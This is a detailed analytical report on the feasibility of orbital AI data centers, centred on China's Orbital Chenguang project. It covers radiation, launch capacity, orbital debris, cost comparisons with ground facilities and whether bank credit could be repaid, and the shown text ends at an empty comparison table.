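Inference in orbit is technically plausible, and neither radiation nor bandwidth rules it out. But it has to compete with ground data centers that do the same job, while processing satellite data in orbit competes with sending that data to the ground over a slow radio link. Inference will follow only if computing in orbit becomes cheap enough.

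### Why training is harder

To train a large model, thousands of chips each work through a different batch of examples and calculate how the model should change, then combine their results so that all of them start the next step with the same model. This can happen every few seconds for months. For a model with a trillion parameters, one set of changes in a 16-bit format is about two terabytes. Sending it takes over two minutes at 120 gigabits per second, but about two seconds over a Blackwell chip's connections. Engineers speed this up by dividing the data among many chips. Researchers are also developing methods that let separate groups of chips combine results less often, which would help satellites, but most large training runs still depend on very fast connections.

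Sending the training data to orbit would not take long. Fifteen trillion tokens of text come to about 60 terabytes, which the laser could transmit in a little over an hour at 120 gigabits per second if it worked as well going up as coming down.

Errors are more serious in training than in answering requests. A wrong answer affects one user, but a wrong number in training can pass into the shared model and from there to every chip. A crash on one chip also holds up the others, which have to wait for it. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips on the ground, unexpected faults interrupted training about once every three hours. At the error rate in Google's beam test, the same number of chips in orbit would have an uncorrectable memory error every nine minutes. An operator could save the model's state more often and restart from the last copy, but each save and restart takes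 time from training.

The satellites that have trained models so far avoided most of these problems by doing all the work on board, as ADA Space did in October in a 45-minute run on one satellite. The cables in Orbital Chenguang's docked stations would ease the communication problem but not the radiation problem. Google's figures imply that a million chips working in step would produce an unnoticed wrong result about every four seconds.

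## Launching the hardware and finding room in orbit

China's rockets carried 338 tonnes of satellites and spacecraft in 2025, according to an analysis by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell in Aviation Week. At that rate, launching a single gigawatt station would take all of China's rockets about 30 years, even if Orbital Chenguang built it almost seven times lighter per watt than Chenguang-1. Reusable rockets could greatly raise the rate. China recovered its first two boosters in the summer of 2026, but by early December it had not flown either again.

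### From watts to launches

Two divisions turn a power target into a number of launches:

mass = power ÷ specific power

flights = mass ÷ payload per flight

A rocket that carries 20 tonnes would need about 3,300 flights to launch one gigawatt of capacity at Chenguang-1's specific power, or 500 flights at 100 watts per kilogram. Most published engineering estimates of specific power are closer to Chenguang-1's than to 100 watts per kilogram.

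| Basis | Watts per kilogram | Mass of 1 GW | Flights of 20 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chenguang-1 | 15 | 67,000 tonnes | 3,300 |
| Turyshev, heavy case | 17 | 59,000 tonnes | 2,950 |
| *Space AI Infrastructure* | 25 | 40,000 tonnes | 2,000 |
| Turyshev, light case | 29 | 34,000 tonnes | 1,700 |
| Starlink v2 mini, with no data center on board | 49 | 20,500 tonnes | 1,030 |
| Musk's claim | 100 | 10,000 tonnes | 500 |

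In Turyshev's breakdown, which is the most detailed, solar panels, batteries and radiators weigh 29.4 kilograms for each kilowatt that reaches the computers, and the rest of the spacecraft raises the total to between 34 and 59 kilograms. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026), a study of AI services in orbit, uses 40 kilograms per kilowatt as a representative value. The Starlink figure is Google's estimate for SpaceX's mass-produced internet satellite, which weighs 575 kilograms and has about 28 kilowatts of solar panels.

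Van Berkel calculates launch costs using Elon Musk's figure of 100 watts per kilogram, which allows ten kilograms of satellite for each kilowatt. The solar arrays in the survey that Turyshev uses produce between 30 and 165 watts per kilogram, so even the best would take up about six of those ten kilograms, leaving four for the chips, radiators, frame and thrusters.

Two medium-sized rockets could carry Orbital Chenguang's first constellation, which would weigh roughly 13 tonnes. The second constellation, due by 2030, would be harder to launch. If it needs about 80 megawatts, it would weigh 3,200 tonnes at 25 watts per kilogram, more than nine times the mass China launched in 2025.

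Launches would also have to continue indefinitely, because replacing worn-out parts of a 10,000-tonne station would take about 2,000 tonnes a year, six times what China launched in 2025.

### What Chinese rockets carry now

Chinese rockets made 89 orbital launch attempts in 2026 up to early December, and four failed. The full-year total is likely to slightly exceed the 93 launches that BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review* counts for China in 2025. ChinaTechNews' *Commercial Space Sector in China Hits Record Launch Cadence* (2026) attributes 70 launches in the first nine months to the commercial sector. That figure is probably the national total, because the state's Long March family made 60 of the year's 89 attempts, leaving only 29 for all other rockets.

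China's payload tonnage is not growing as clearly as its number of launches. *Satellite statistics*, on McDowell's website Jonathan's Space Pages, lists 214.5 tonnes of Chinese payload in 2026 up to about September, a pace of just under 300 tonnes a year. The United States had launched 1,811 tonnes by then, more than eight times as much, with fewer than twice as many launches.

The average Chinese launch in 2025 carried only 3.6 tonnes, so a program of 20-tonne flights would need much larger rockets as well as more of them. Kinetica-1, the small rocket that launched Chenguang-1, carries about one tonne on average, so launching a 10,000-tonne station with it would take more than 9,000 flights. The rocket's operator began a schedule of monthly launches in July 2026, according to 付.

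### The payload that reaches a dawn-dusk orbit

Rocket makers usually advertise the payload to a low orbit that runs roughly west to east. A dawn-dusk orbit at 700 to 800 kilometers is harder to reach. The Earth's rotation gives an eastward launch about 350 meters per second of speed at Jiuquan and 440 at Hainan, but a rocket flying nearly over the poles gets no help from the rotation and has to cancel a little eastward motion. Climbing from 200 to 750 kilometers takes about another 300 meters per second.

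The Long March 12 shows how much this costs. CASC gives its payload as at least 12 tonnes to low orbit, but only 6 to a sun-synchronous orbit at 700 kilometers. Applying the same ratio to the reusable rockets gives a rough idea of what they could deliver to Orbital Chenguang's stations:

| Rocket | Usual low-orbit figure | To a 700 km sun-synchronous orbit | Flights for 10,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
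| Long March 8A | Makers quote the higher orbit | 7 tonnes | 1,430 |
| Long March 12 | 12 tonnes | 6 tonnes | 1,670 |
| Long March 10B, booster recovered | about 16 tonnes | about 8 tonnes (estimate) | 1,250 |
| Zhuque-3, current version, booster recovered | about 8 tonnes | about 4 tonnes (estimate) | 2,500 |
| Zhuque-3, planned longer version, booster recovered | 18.3 tonnes | about 9 tonnes (estimate) | 1,100 |

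None of these rockets can lift close to 20 tonnes. Building one lightweight station between 2031 and 2035 with the Long March 10B would take 250 flights a year, nearly three times China's total launches in 2026 up to early December. A station with Chenguang-1's power per kilogram would take almost 1,700 flights a year.

A much bigger rocket would reduce the number of launches. CASC plans to fly its Long March 9 in the early 2030s, and if it could take 50 tonnes to this orbit, a 10,000-tonne station would need 200 flights. *Space AI Infrastructure* also predicts that general-purpose data centers in orbit will depend on fully reusable heavy rockets. SpaceX has achieved growth on this scale, going from 13 Falcon launches in 2019 to about 165 in 2025. But it had been reusing boosters since 2017, and Orbital Chenguang's third phase begins in just over four years.

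### Reusable rockets in late 2026

China recovered a rocket booster for the first time on 10 July 2026, on the Long March 10B's maiden flight from Hainan. According to Global Times' *China enters rocket recovery era* (2026), the first stage came down vertically into a net on a platform at sea, more than 300 kilometers from the launch site. The second stage put its satellite into orbit as planned.

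The Zhuque-3, built by the private company LandSpace, followed on 19 August with the first Chinese landing on legs. Its first stage separated 137 seconds after liftoff and touched down in Gansu province, according to Xinhua's *China launches Zhuque-3, achieving its first rocket recovery on land* (2026). Its nine engines burn methane and liquid oxygen, and both stages are mostly stainless steel. Spaceflight Now reported that videos showed a fire at the base of the booster after landing.

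The fire does not seem to have ruined the engines. Citing a LandSpace press release of 20 November, Chu (2026) reports in *All 9 recovered engines from China’s Zhuque-3 reusable rocket pass acceptance tests* that technicians took the engines apart, replaced some fasteners and fired them again for about 185 seconds. LandSpace considers all nine fit to fly. Chu mentions no similar clearance for the rest of the booster.

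LandSpace is behind schedule. CGTN's *China's LandSpace targets new Zhuque-3 recovery test in Q2 of 2026* (2026) reported in February that the company hoped to recover a booster by June and refly one in the last quarter. It recovered one in August but had not reflown one by early December. A delay of a few months is normal for this work, and SpaceX took 15 months to go from its first landing to its first reuse.

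Other Chinese rockets are further behind. The Long March 12A reached orbit in December 2025 but lost its booster. The Long March 12B and the private Pallas-1, both designed to be reusable, made successful first flights in 2026, while the Tianlong-3 failed on its first attempt in April. China therefore has several chances to make reuse work, and Orbital Chenguang does not depend on any one company.

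### The price per kilogram

LandSpace wants to bring the Zhuque-3's price below 20,000 yuan ($3,000) per kilogram. According to Chu, the first stage accounts for about 70% of the cost of building the rocket, and fuel for 1% to 3% of launch expenses. If a booster flew ten times and needed no repairs, the hardware for each flight would cost about 37% as much as a new rocket, with 30% for a new upper stage and 7% for a tenth of the booster.

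The saving per kilogram is smaller because the booster has to keep some fuel for landing. The current Zhuque-3 can lift about 12 tonnes to low orbit if LandSpace discards the booster, but only about 8 if it recovers it. The cost per kilogram would fall to about 55% of the original figure, not counting any repairs.

In 2025 the operator of the Thousand Sails internet constellation offered up to 1.336 billion yuan to launch 94 satellites on seven rockets. At about 300 kilograms per satellite, that is roughly 47,000 yuan, or $7,000, per kilogram, which gives some idea of current Chinese prices. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use $3,600 per kilogram for a reusable Falcon 9, so LandSpace's target would bring Chinese prices to about the level SpaceX already charges.

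At 47,000 yuan per kilogram, the full 57.7 billion yuan of bank credit would pay to launch about 1,200 tonnes, with nothing left for the satellites. At LandSpace's target price, it would pay to launch about 2,900 tonnes, less than a third of the mass of the lightest gigawatt station.

### Competing claims on rockets and frequencies

Orbital Chenguang would have to share these rockets with two satellite internet constellations. China SatNet plans about 13,000 satellites for its Guowang network, and Shanghai's Thousand Sails, or Qianfan, project plans about 15,000. If they averaged 350 kilograms each, the 28,000 satellites would weigh about 9,800 tonnes, almost as much as the lightest gigawatt station.

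Both constellations are already short of launches. Thousand Sails aimed for 648 satellites by the end of 2025 but had launched 108. State rockets still handle much of the launching, although ChinaTechNews describes the two networks as relying heavily on private rockets. Guangming Online's *China successfully launches Qianfan polar-orbit Group 15 satellites* (2026) reports that a Long March 8A carried one Thousand Sails group from Hainan on 5 July 2026.

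International rules give operators of internet constellations another reason to hurry. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits. *The Final Frontier*, a report by a US congressional commission on China (USCC), calls orbit locations "a scarce resource". The first country to file plans for a constellation gains priority over later applicants whose signals might interfere with its own.

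To keep that priority, the operator has to start using its frequencies within seven years of filing. It then has two years to launch 10% of the satellites, five to launch half and seven to launch them all. If it misses a deadline, the ITU cuts the permitted size of the constellation. China filed for Guowang in 2020, so half the constellation is due by 2032 and the rest by 2034, when Orbital Chenguang wants to launch its gigawatt stations.

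The internet constellations may also help the project in the long run, because they give rocket companies a reason to build factories and launch pads that later customers can use. Scientific American's *China’s long march to reusable rocketry hits another milestone* describes the Long March 10B as crucial to China's plans for such networks. Orbital Chenguang is too small a customer to pay for a new rocket, so it needs demand from other satellite operators to bring launch prices down.

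In the last days of December 2025, China filed plans for two far larger constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2, with 96,714 satellites each. The applicant was a newly created radio spectrum institute in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing. No public document links either filing to Orbital Chenguang or the Astro-future Institute, so the filings are not evidence that the project has secured a place in orbit.

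The filings also do not show that anyone will build 193,428 satellites. Filing is cheap compared with building, and countries often ask for more than they expect to use. The first satellite of each constellation is due by the end of 2032, and about 9,700 of each by the end of 2034. An ITU filing for data center stations at 700 to 800 kilometers would be more relevant to Orbital Chenguang, but it would reserve frequencies, not physical space. No international body assigns paths in low orbit or directs traffic there.

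### Room in the dawn-dusk band

Satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit at 750 kilometers follow one another around a ring about 44,800 kilometers long. Sixteen stations spaced evenly around one ring would be 2,800 kilometers apart, and operators can add more rings at slightly different heights. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think this band of orbits has room for thousands of gigawatts of computing.

That is geometrically plausible, but it requires close coordination. If the station's modules flew separately, there would be far more objects to keep apart. *The Case for Space-Based Particle Colliders* (2026) cites an IEEE Spectrum estimate of about 4,300 satellites for one gigawatt. In Turyshev's example, the same power takes 10,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each, which would be only 4.5 kilometers apart on a single ring.

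A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit can cross the equator at dawn heading either north or south. If two operators chose opposite directions at the same height, their satellites would approach each other almost head-on, at about 15 kilometers a second. Radar satellites that also need steady sunlight, such as Europe's Sentinel-1 and Canada's RADARSAT-2, already use the band. Sun-synchronous satellites that cross the equator at other times of day also pass through it, mostly near the poles.

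Dead objects are harder to deal with because nobody can steer them. Aviation Week reports that the tracking catalog listed 32,214 objects at the end of 2025, of which 14,300 were active payloads. Most of the rest were dead satellites, used rocket stages and fragments. Two of the worst debris events happened close to the planned altitude. China tested an anti-satellite weapon at about 860 kilometers in 2007, and an American and a Russian satellite collided at about 790 kilometers in 2009.

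Air drag clears debris from the lowest orbits within a few years, but the air is much thinner higher up. Debris typically lasts for decades at 700 kilometers and for more than a century at 800. The 8-tonne European satellite Envisat stopped responding in 2012 at a height of about 765 kilometers, and engineers expect it to stay in orbit for about 150 years.

### Collision risk for a very large station

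A larger station would be hit more often. If about 2,500 tracked objects are between 700 and 800 kilometers up at any moment, moving at an average of 10 kilometers a second relative to a station, a rough calculation suggests that about 12 a year would pass through each square kilometer facing their direction of approach. Starcloud's proposed 5-gigawatt station would have solar panels 4 kilometers on each side, or 16 square kilometers. Panels that face the Sun in a dawn-dusk orbit are edge-on to the direction of travel, which might halve the number of hits.

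A station could dodge the tracked objects, but it would have to do so often. Tracking is imprecise, so controllers also have to avoid near misses. With a safety margin of one kilometer on every side, a station two kilometers across could get as many as 200 collision warnings a year.

Each avoidance maneuver would take little fuel. Changing the station's speed by one centimeter a second shifts it 2.6 kilometers along its orbit within a day. For a 10,000-tonne station, that takes ten newtons of thrust, about the weight of a liter of water, for roughly three hours. It is harder to push a wide, flexible structure without making it sway, especially during construction, when new modules might be docking several times a week. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues prefer groups of small satellites partly because a single large structure would make collision avoidance more cumbersome.

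A station cannot dodge pieces too small to track. The European Space Agency estimates that about 1.2 million fragments in orbit are between 1 and 10 centimeters across, more than 20 times the number of larger objects. If the same ratio holds at this height, a station would take more than 100 hits a year per square kilometer of panel, even with the panels edge-on. Most fragments would punch through a thin panel, destroying a few solar cells. But a hit on a docking joint or a main coolant pipe could disable a whole section and create more debris.

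The station would have to leave orbit at the end of its life. Lowering its 10,000 tonnes far enough for atmospheric drag to bring it down would take about 100 tonnes of propellant with efficient electric thrusters. That is a manageable 1% of the station's mass, but the thrusters would still have to work. A station that lost control at 750 kilometers would leave 1,250 times Envisat's mass in an orbit where debris can last for a century.

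## The cost compared with a data center on the ground

An orbital data center built today would cost an estimated one and a half to about four times as much as one on the ground, including chips. The rocket and the satellite account for nearly all of the difference. The gap could close in the 2030s if launches become about 15 times cheaper, but a Chinese company has less to gain from orbit than an American one because China has cheap electricity and a fast-growing grid. At today's costs, the full 57.7 billion yuan of credit would buy about 6% of a one-gigawatt station, and that share would probably not earn enough to repay the loan.

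### The two bills, line by line

*To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares the cost of the same computers in orbit and in a data center on the ground. Its example, two servers with a total of sixteen Nvidia B300 chips, uses 30.5 kilowatts.

| Cost in 2026 | In orbit | On the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, networking and storage | $0.98 million | $0.99 million |
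| Satellite, or building with power and cooling | $1.5 million | $0.38 million |
| Launch | $1.6 million | none |
| **Total to build** | **$4.1 million** | **$1.4 million** |
| Useful life of satellite or building | 5 years | 15 years |
| Yearly cost of capital | 15% | 10.3% |
| Computers, per chip per hour | $2.00 | $1.81 |
| Satellite and launch, or building, per chip per hour | $6.29 | $0.36 |
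| Operation, per chip per hour | $0.36 | $0.21 |
| **Total per chip per hour** | **$8.64** | **$2.37** |
| Total after faults and spares | $10.91 | $2.49 |

The satellite cost covers the frame, shielding, solar panels, batteries, radiators and thrusters. The equivalent spending on the ground goes to a building, chillers, transformers and a grid connection. Operating costs for a data center in orbit are mainly for ground control and communications, while those for one on the ground are mainly for electricity and technicians.

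Computers make up 72% of the cost of building a data center on the ground but only 24% in orbit, where the rocket costs more than the computers. Other estimates of the ground share are similar, at 68% in Forethought's model and 60% in an Epoch AI figure that van Berkel cites. If launches became cheap, chips would be the largest cost in orbit too.

The launch line implies a satellite of about one tonne, or roughly 30 watts per kilogram. Chenguang-1 has half as much power per kilogram, so a satellite with its ratio would weigh twice as much for the same power and cost twice as much to launch.

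The gap between orbit and ground is wider in hourly cost than in building cost because the satellite has a short life and expensive financing. If the orbital operator could raise money at the ground operator's rate of 10.3%, the satellite and its launch would cost about $5.70 per chip per hour instead of $6.29. A Chinese bank loan at 3% would lower that to about $4.80, still 13 times the ground figure.

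A satellite that lasted 15 years would help more, cutting the line to about $3.70 at the original cost of capital, but someone would have to replace its chips during that time. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* assumes a frame that lasts 10 to 15 years while its parts are replaced. Orbital Chenguang's docked modules might allow something similar.

Such repairs may save little money. Tomaswick (2026), in *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?*, describes a newer paper by Turyshev on replacing only the computing modules and keeping the solar panels. This cuts the mass to launch by 43% but the cost of each calculation by only 10%, because the new chips are expensive. Replacing only the processors and keeping the old networking equipment makes each calculation 15% more expensive than replacing all the computer hardware, because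 the old data links slow the new chips.

### How much free sunlight can save

Electricity accounts for about 8% of the cost of AI computing on the ground in this example. Nishball and colleagues assume a price of 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, chips that draw 80% of their maximum power, and 35% more electricity for cooling and other equipment. On those assumptions, electricity makes up about 18 cents of the $2.37 hourly cost per chip. NSDPI gives a similar range for ground data centers, 7% to 13% of operating costs.

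A data center in orbit also replaces the building, the cooling plant and the technicians. Together with electricity, these cost 57 cents per chip per hour on the ground, so an orbital operator could spend no more than that on everything except chips and still match the cost on the ground. With a five-year life and a 10.3% cost of capital, 57 cents an hour pays for about $10 per watt of satellite, launch and operations, while satellite and launch alone now cost about $100 per watt.

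Avoiding the wait for a grid connection is also worth money. The wait is about seven years in northern Virginia. Nishball and colleagues estimate that getting a 200-megawatt site running six months early is worth $400 million to $500 million, or $2 to $2.50 per watt. Building in orbit costs about $89 per watt more than building on the ground. If each six months saved is worth $2 to $2.50 per watt, building in orbit would have to save roughly 20 years of waiting to make up the difference.

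Ground operators can also avoid the wait for a grid connection by installing their own gas turbines or other generators, which is cheaper than building in orbit. A site's infrastructure then costs $15 to $20 per watt, compared with $12 to $15 for a site on the grid.

### Why the estimates differ

The launch bill depends on two numbers:

launch cost per watt = launch price per kilogram ÷ watts per kilogram

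Van Berkel assumes a launch cost of $200 per kilogram and uses Musk's figure of 100 watts per kilogram, which gives $2 per watt, or $2 billion for a gigawatt. At $1,500 per kilogram and Chenguang-1's 15 watts per kilogram, launching a gigawatt would cost $100 billion. Studies disagree mostly because they choose different values within these ranges.

Google's often-quoted threshold of $200 per kilogram is the price at which launching a satellite would cost about as much as the electricity for a data center on the ground. At that price, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculated that launching a Starlink-type satellite would cost $810 a year per kilowatt, spread over the satellite's life. American data centers spend $570 to $3,000 a year per kilowatt on electricity. The researchers left out the cost of building the satellite and said theirs was not a full economic analysis.

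The researchers expect launch prices to reach that level around 2035 if they keep falling by 20% each time the total mass SpaceX has launched doubles. That would take about 180 Starship flights a year. With 70% fewer flights, they expect a price of about $300 per kilogram.

Turyshev includes the satellite. For orbit to compete, it has to meet this condition:

(launch price + building price per kilogram) × kilograms per kilowatt + data links + operations ≤ cost of ground infrastructure per kilowatt

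Ground infrastructure costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, excluding chips. To match that, a satellite weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt would have to be built and launched for $250 to $1,000 per kilogram, before the cost of links and operations. Chenguang-1 weighs about 67 kilograms per kilowatt, which would lower the range to $150 to $600. The public price of a Falcon 9 launch alone is about $3,400 per kilogram.

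Other studies use much lower prices for SpaceX's current rockets. Nishball and colleagues put Falcon 9 at $1,400 to $1,800 per kilogram, and the consultancy Bain & Company uses $600. That low price helps explain why Bain has the most favorable estimate of present costs, at only 50% more than on the ground. Bain's figures also aren't quite consistent. It expects a gigawatt to take about 1,000 Falcon 9 flights, which at $600 per kilogram comes to around $1.4 billion for 100 megawatts. That is roughly half of what other studies allow for the chips, yet Bain's brief describes launch as costing more than the computing hardware.

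The cost ratio depends almost as much on whether a study counts the chips. According to Wallstreetcn, a Barclays note in June 2026 put the five-year cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity at $51 billion in orbit and $16 billion on the ground. Fierce Network's *Space data centers* gives almost identical figures, $51.1 billion and $15.9 billion, from a model by Andrew McCalip, an engineer at Varda Space Industries. That model leaves out the chips, and Barclays probably relied on it. Adding Forethought's $25.6 billion for chips to both costs would reduce the ratio of orbital to ground cost from about 3.2 to 1.8.

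The Barclays analyst also assumed that data centers in orbit would need slow, radiation-hardened chips, and concluded that they would not threaten operators on the ground for ten years. The assumption about chips is out of date, because the Nvidia and Google chips already in orbit are ordinary data center models.

NSDPI ran McCalip's model with different inputs and got $135.6 billion, again without chips. It assumed that the satellites spend 60% of their time in sunlight, but a dawn-dusk orbit gives about 97%. Correcting this alone would cut the total to roughly $84 billion. Even at a launch price of $1 per kilogram, the original inputs gave $58.9 billion, because the satellites cost $22 per watt to build.

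Two other estimates also put the cost in orbit at several times the cost on the ground. Wood Mackenzie's *Orbital Data Centres Cost Three Times More Than Terrestrial Alternatives* gives $170 billion for a gigawatt, about 60% of it for launch and satellites. The Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026) compares $75 per watt in orbit with $17 on the ground before chips. Its case for orbit is that the next generation of ground sites is heading toward $100 per watt. If more expensive chips cause that increase, an orbital operator would have to pay for them too.

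The consulting firm BCG also accounts for the risk of losing whole satellites. It expects launch costs to fall by two-thirds and satellite weight by half within five to ten years. A data center in orbit would then cost 1.8 times as much as one on the ground if 30% of satellites fail, and 1.5 times as much if 10% do.

The table puts the estimates on a similar footing by adding $25.6 billion per gigawatt for chips wherever a study left them out.

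| Estimate | Launch price per kilogram | Cost in orbit, with the ground as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bain & Company, today | about $600 | 1.5 |
| Barclays, today | not given | 1.8 |
| The Futurum Group, today | not given | 2.4 |
| BCG, today | $1,500 | 2.5–3 |
| Nishball and colleagues, cost to build today | $1,400–1,800 | 3.0 |
| Wood Mackenzie, today | not given | more than 3 |
| NSDPI, today | $1,600 | 3.8 |
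| Forethought, future | $250 | 1.3 |
| Turyshev's latest paper, future | $100 | 1.19–1.29 |
| Forethought, future | $100 | 0.93 |
| Forethought, future | $50 | 0.81 |

At $100 per kilogram, Turyshev still finds orbit more expensive, while Forethought finds it 7% cheaper. Forethought assumes that 9% of computing capacity fails each year and adds about 40% more launches and supporting hardware to compensate, but it keeps the cost of chips the same in every scenario. The $2.6 billion saving would disappear if an orbital operator had to buy just 10% more chips than a ground operator. Nishball and colleagues assume 20% spares in orbit and up to 5% on the ground.

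The highest figure comes from Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data center energy, who said in autumn 2026 that a data center in orbit could cost up to 100 times as much as one on the ground, according to TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*. Published models all give much lower figures, and she may have had small prototypes in mind. Travis Beals, who leads Google's orbital project, does not expect orbit to be cheaper within five years. Nishball and colleagues expect the costs to be equal around 2040.

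### Cheap power and scarce chips in China

These studies mostly use American prices, and Turyshev warns that the comparison needs local figures for electricity, construction and delays. Orbit looks worse with Chinese figures.

Industrial users on China's east coast typically pay 0.6 to 0.8 yuan per kilowatt-hour, or about 9 to 12 cents. Power is cheaper in the west. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were offering large data centers subsidies that could halve their power bills, bringing the price down to about 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, or just under 6 cents. At that price, electricity for the sixteen-chip example would cost 12 cents per chip per hour, or 5% of the total.

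Google's threshold for launch costs would also have to be lower in western China, at about $150 per kilogram instead of $200, to match the cost of electricity there. A kilowatt of computing would use about $610 of electricity a year, including a fifth extra for cooling and losses. Tomaswick reports that in Turyshev's latest paper, a data center in orbit breaks even when launch costs $100 per kilogram only if electricity on the ground costs around 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is about 1.7 yuan, more than four times the subsidized western price.

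China's grid is also growing fast. The country used about 10.4 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 5% more than in 2024, and added over 500 gigawatts of generating capacity, mostly solar and wind. A one-gigawatt data center running all year would use less than 0.1% of the electricity China uses. The International Energy Agency estimated that Chinese data centers used about 100 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024, or 1% of the country's electricity. In the United States the share is about 4%, according to NSDPI.

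The objection that China lacks advanced chips rather than electricity is therefore strong. The western subsidies went only to data centers with Chinese-made chips, which need more power for the same work. Local governments offset this by cutting electricity prices, which costs far less than launching solar panels. Reuters reported in July 2025 that many new Chinese data centers were using only 20% to 30% of their capacity. Demand has grown since then, but a company with unused space in a finished data center does not need to build one in orbit.

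Chips are also the tighter limit outside China, so adding data center capacity in orbit would not increase the supply of chips. Nishball and colleagues expect data center capacity to exceed chip supply for the next few years, even though their capacity figures exclude China.

Supporters of the Beijing project can reasonably reply that national averages hide local shortages. Beijing is short of land and water, and for years it has restricted new data centers and charged inefficient ones extra for power. A local grid can be full even when the country has electricity to spare, and wind and solar farms in the west need long transmission lines to reach eastern cities.

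But data travels more easily than electricity, so for Beijing the practical alternative to orbit is a site in a neighboring province. Zhangjiakou and Ulanqab, two data center cities with plenty of wind power, are within about 350 kilometers of Beijing. A signal can get there and back by optical fiber in about 4 milliseconds, no longer than the shortest round trip to one of the planned stations.

Long-term demand is a better argument, because nobody knows how much computing AI will need in 2040. Wood Mackenzie forecasts that the world's data centers will use 3,700 billion kilowatt-hours that year, eight times as much as in 2026. If China accounted for half, its data centers would need about 1,850 billion kilowatt-hours. China's total electricity use grew by about 500 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, so less than four years of growth at that pace would cover that need. Data centers in orbit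 would become necessary only if demand rose far above this forecast or the government stopped construction on the ground.

### What the credit would buy

The $8.4 billion in credit comes to $8.40 per watt if spread over one gigawatt. A ground data center costs about $45 per watt, including chips, so the credit would pay for less than a fifth of a gigawatt on the ground and much less in orbit.

| Use of the full $8.4 billion | Capacity |
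|---|---|
| Ground data center with chips, at $45 per watt | 187 MW |
| Orbital data center with chips, at today's $134 per watt | 63 MW |
| Orbital data center with chips, at Wood Mackenzie's $170 per watt | 49 MW |
| Launch only, at $1,500 per kilogram and 15 watts per kilogram | 84 MW |
| Launch only, at $1,500 per kilogram and 100 watts per kilogram | 560 MW |

Both launch-only rows cover the launch of 5,600 tonnes and leave no money for satellites or chips. Chips for 560 megawatts would cost another $14 billion at Forethought's price. The assumed launch price is also low, since recent Chinese contracts cost nearly five times as much.

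The credit looks more useful for Orbital Chenguang's nearer targets. Launching the 13 tonnes of its first constellation at recent Chinese prices would cost about 610 million yuan, roughly 1% of the credit but more than the company appears to have raised from investors. A modest loan could therefore help substantially by 2027. Launching the second constellation, which would weigh an estimated 3,200 tonnes, would cost 64 billion yuan even at LandSpace's target price, more than all the credit.

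### Whether the income could repay the banks

If Orbital Chenguang borrowed the full 57.7 billion yuan at 3% and repaid it evenly over a satellite's five-year life, it would pay about 12.6 billion yuan a year, or $1.8 billion. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of AI capacity can earn $12 billion to $13 billion a year. At that rate, the 63 megawatts in orbit would earn about $790 million a year, less than half of the annual loan payments.

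A ten-year loan would lower the payments to about $985 million a year, but the income would not cover them. The company would also have to replace its satellites halfway through the loan. Those revenue figures also come from a market with the newest Nvidia chips, and Chinese chips would probably earn less per watt.

Spending the same loan on a data center on the ground would be much safer. A 187-megawatt data center could earn about $2.3 billion a year and would spend around $180 million of that on operations. The rest would be enough to make the loan payments over five years, and the building would last another ten years.

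Orbital Chenguang would need about 147 megawatts in orbit to cover the payments on the five-year loan, before operating costs. The credit would pay for this capacity only if the complete system, including chips, cost no more than $57 per watt. Computers cost about $32 per watt, which leaves $25 per watt for the satellite and launch, which now cost about $100 per watt. In Forethought's scenario with launch at $100 per kilogram, the complete system costs $35 per watt, well below the $57 limit.

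Revenue from ordinary AI work could not support much debt for the first constellation either. At the same revenue per watt, its 200 kilowatts would earn about $2.5 million a year, or 17 million yuan. Launching the constellation would cost about 35 times that. Lenders would have to rely on customers who pay for something a ground data center can't offer, such as faster results from satellite images, or on a government guarantee.

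### When orbit would win

Cheap launches are necessary but not enough. The budget for everything except chips is about $10 per watt, or $9 at the subsidized power price in western China. With launch at $100 per kilogram and satellites that produce 100 watts per kilogram, launch would cost only $1 per watt. The satellite, including operations, could then cost no more than $8 or $9 per watt, compared with the $22 that NSDPI assumes for a mass-produced Starlink.

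The hardware would also have to fail less often. Turyshev calculates that losing 10% of satellites a year raises the cost of the computing they deliver over five years by 27%, and losing 20% raises it by 58%. In BCG's most optimistic case, with Starship in full service and only 5% of satellites failing, a data center in orbit still costs 10% more than one on the ground.

The cost gap could narrow sooner if it becomes harder to build data centers on the ground. Nishball and colleagues find that costs could be nearly equal by the early 2030s if new ground capacity peaks in 2028 and stays low while chip production keeps growing. This could happen in the United States if local opposition and grid delays get worse. It is less likely in China, where the government is moving data centers toward power sources in the west of the country.

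An orbital data center can also be worth using at a higher price than one on the ground if the work is suited to orbit. *Deep Tech to Space* (2026), a study funded by the European Space Agency, finds orbital data centers promising for processing data that satellites collect, but not yet competitive for general computing. BCG suggests another use, handling data that a government does not want to pass through foreign networks. A Chinese ministry might pay extra for either service, but such customers would need far less than a gigawatt.

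For general computing, the cost depends heavily on who owns the rockets. According to Fierce Network, McCalip argues that a company that buys its launches and satellites from others, and so pays each supplier's profit margin, will never get its costs low enough. Orbital Chenguang bought its first satellite from Spacety and its launch from another company. It would need Chinese launch prices to fall from about $7,000 per kilogram to around $100, but LandSpace's published target is $3,000.

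## How the project compares with American plans

Chenguang-1 is more powerful than any data center satellite that the main American projects had launched by early December 2026. Orbital Chenguang next needs large rockets, money it can spend and permission for a constellation, and it is far behind most of those projects in getting them.

Four American projects make the best comparison. SpaceX wants to launch up to a million satellites under the name Starmind. Google is testing its AI chips in orbit in a research project called Suncatcher. The startup Starcloud has asked to launch 88,000 satellites. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, calls its plan Project Sunrise.

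| Project | Hardware launched | Permission for a constellation | Rockets | Money | Stated dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
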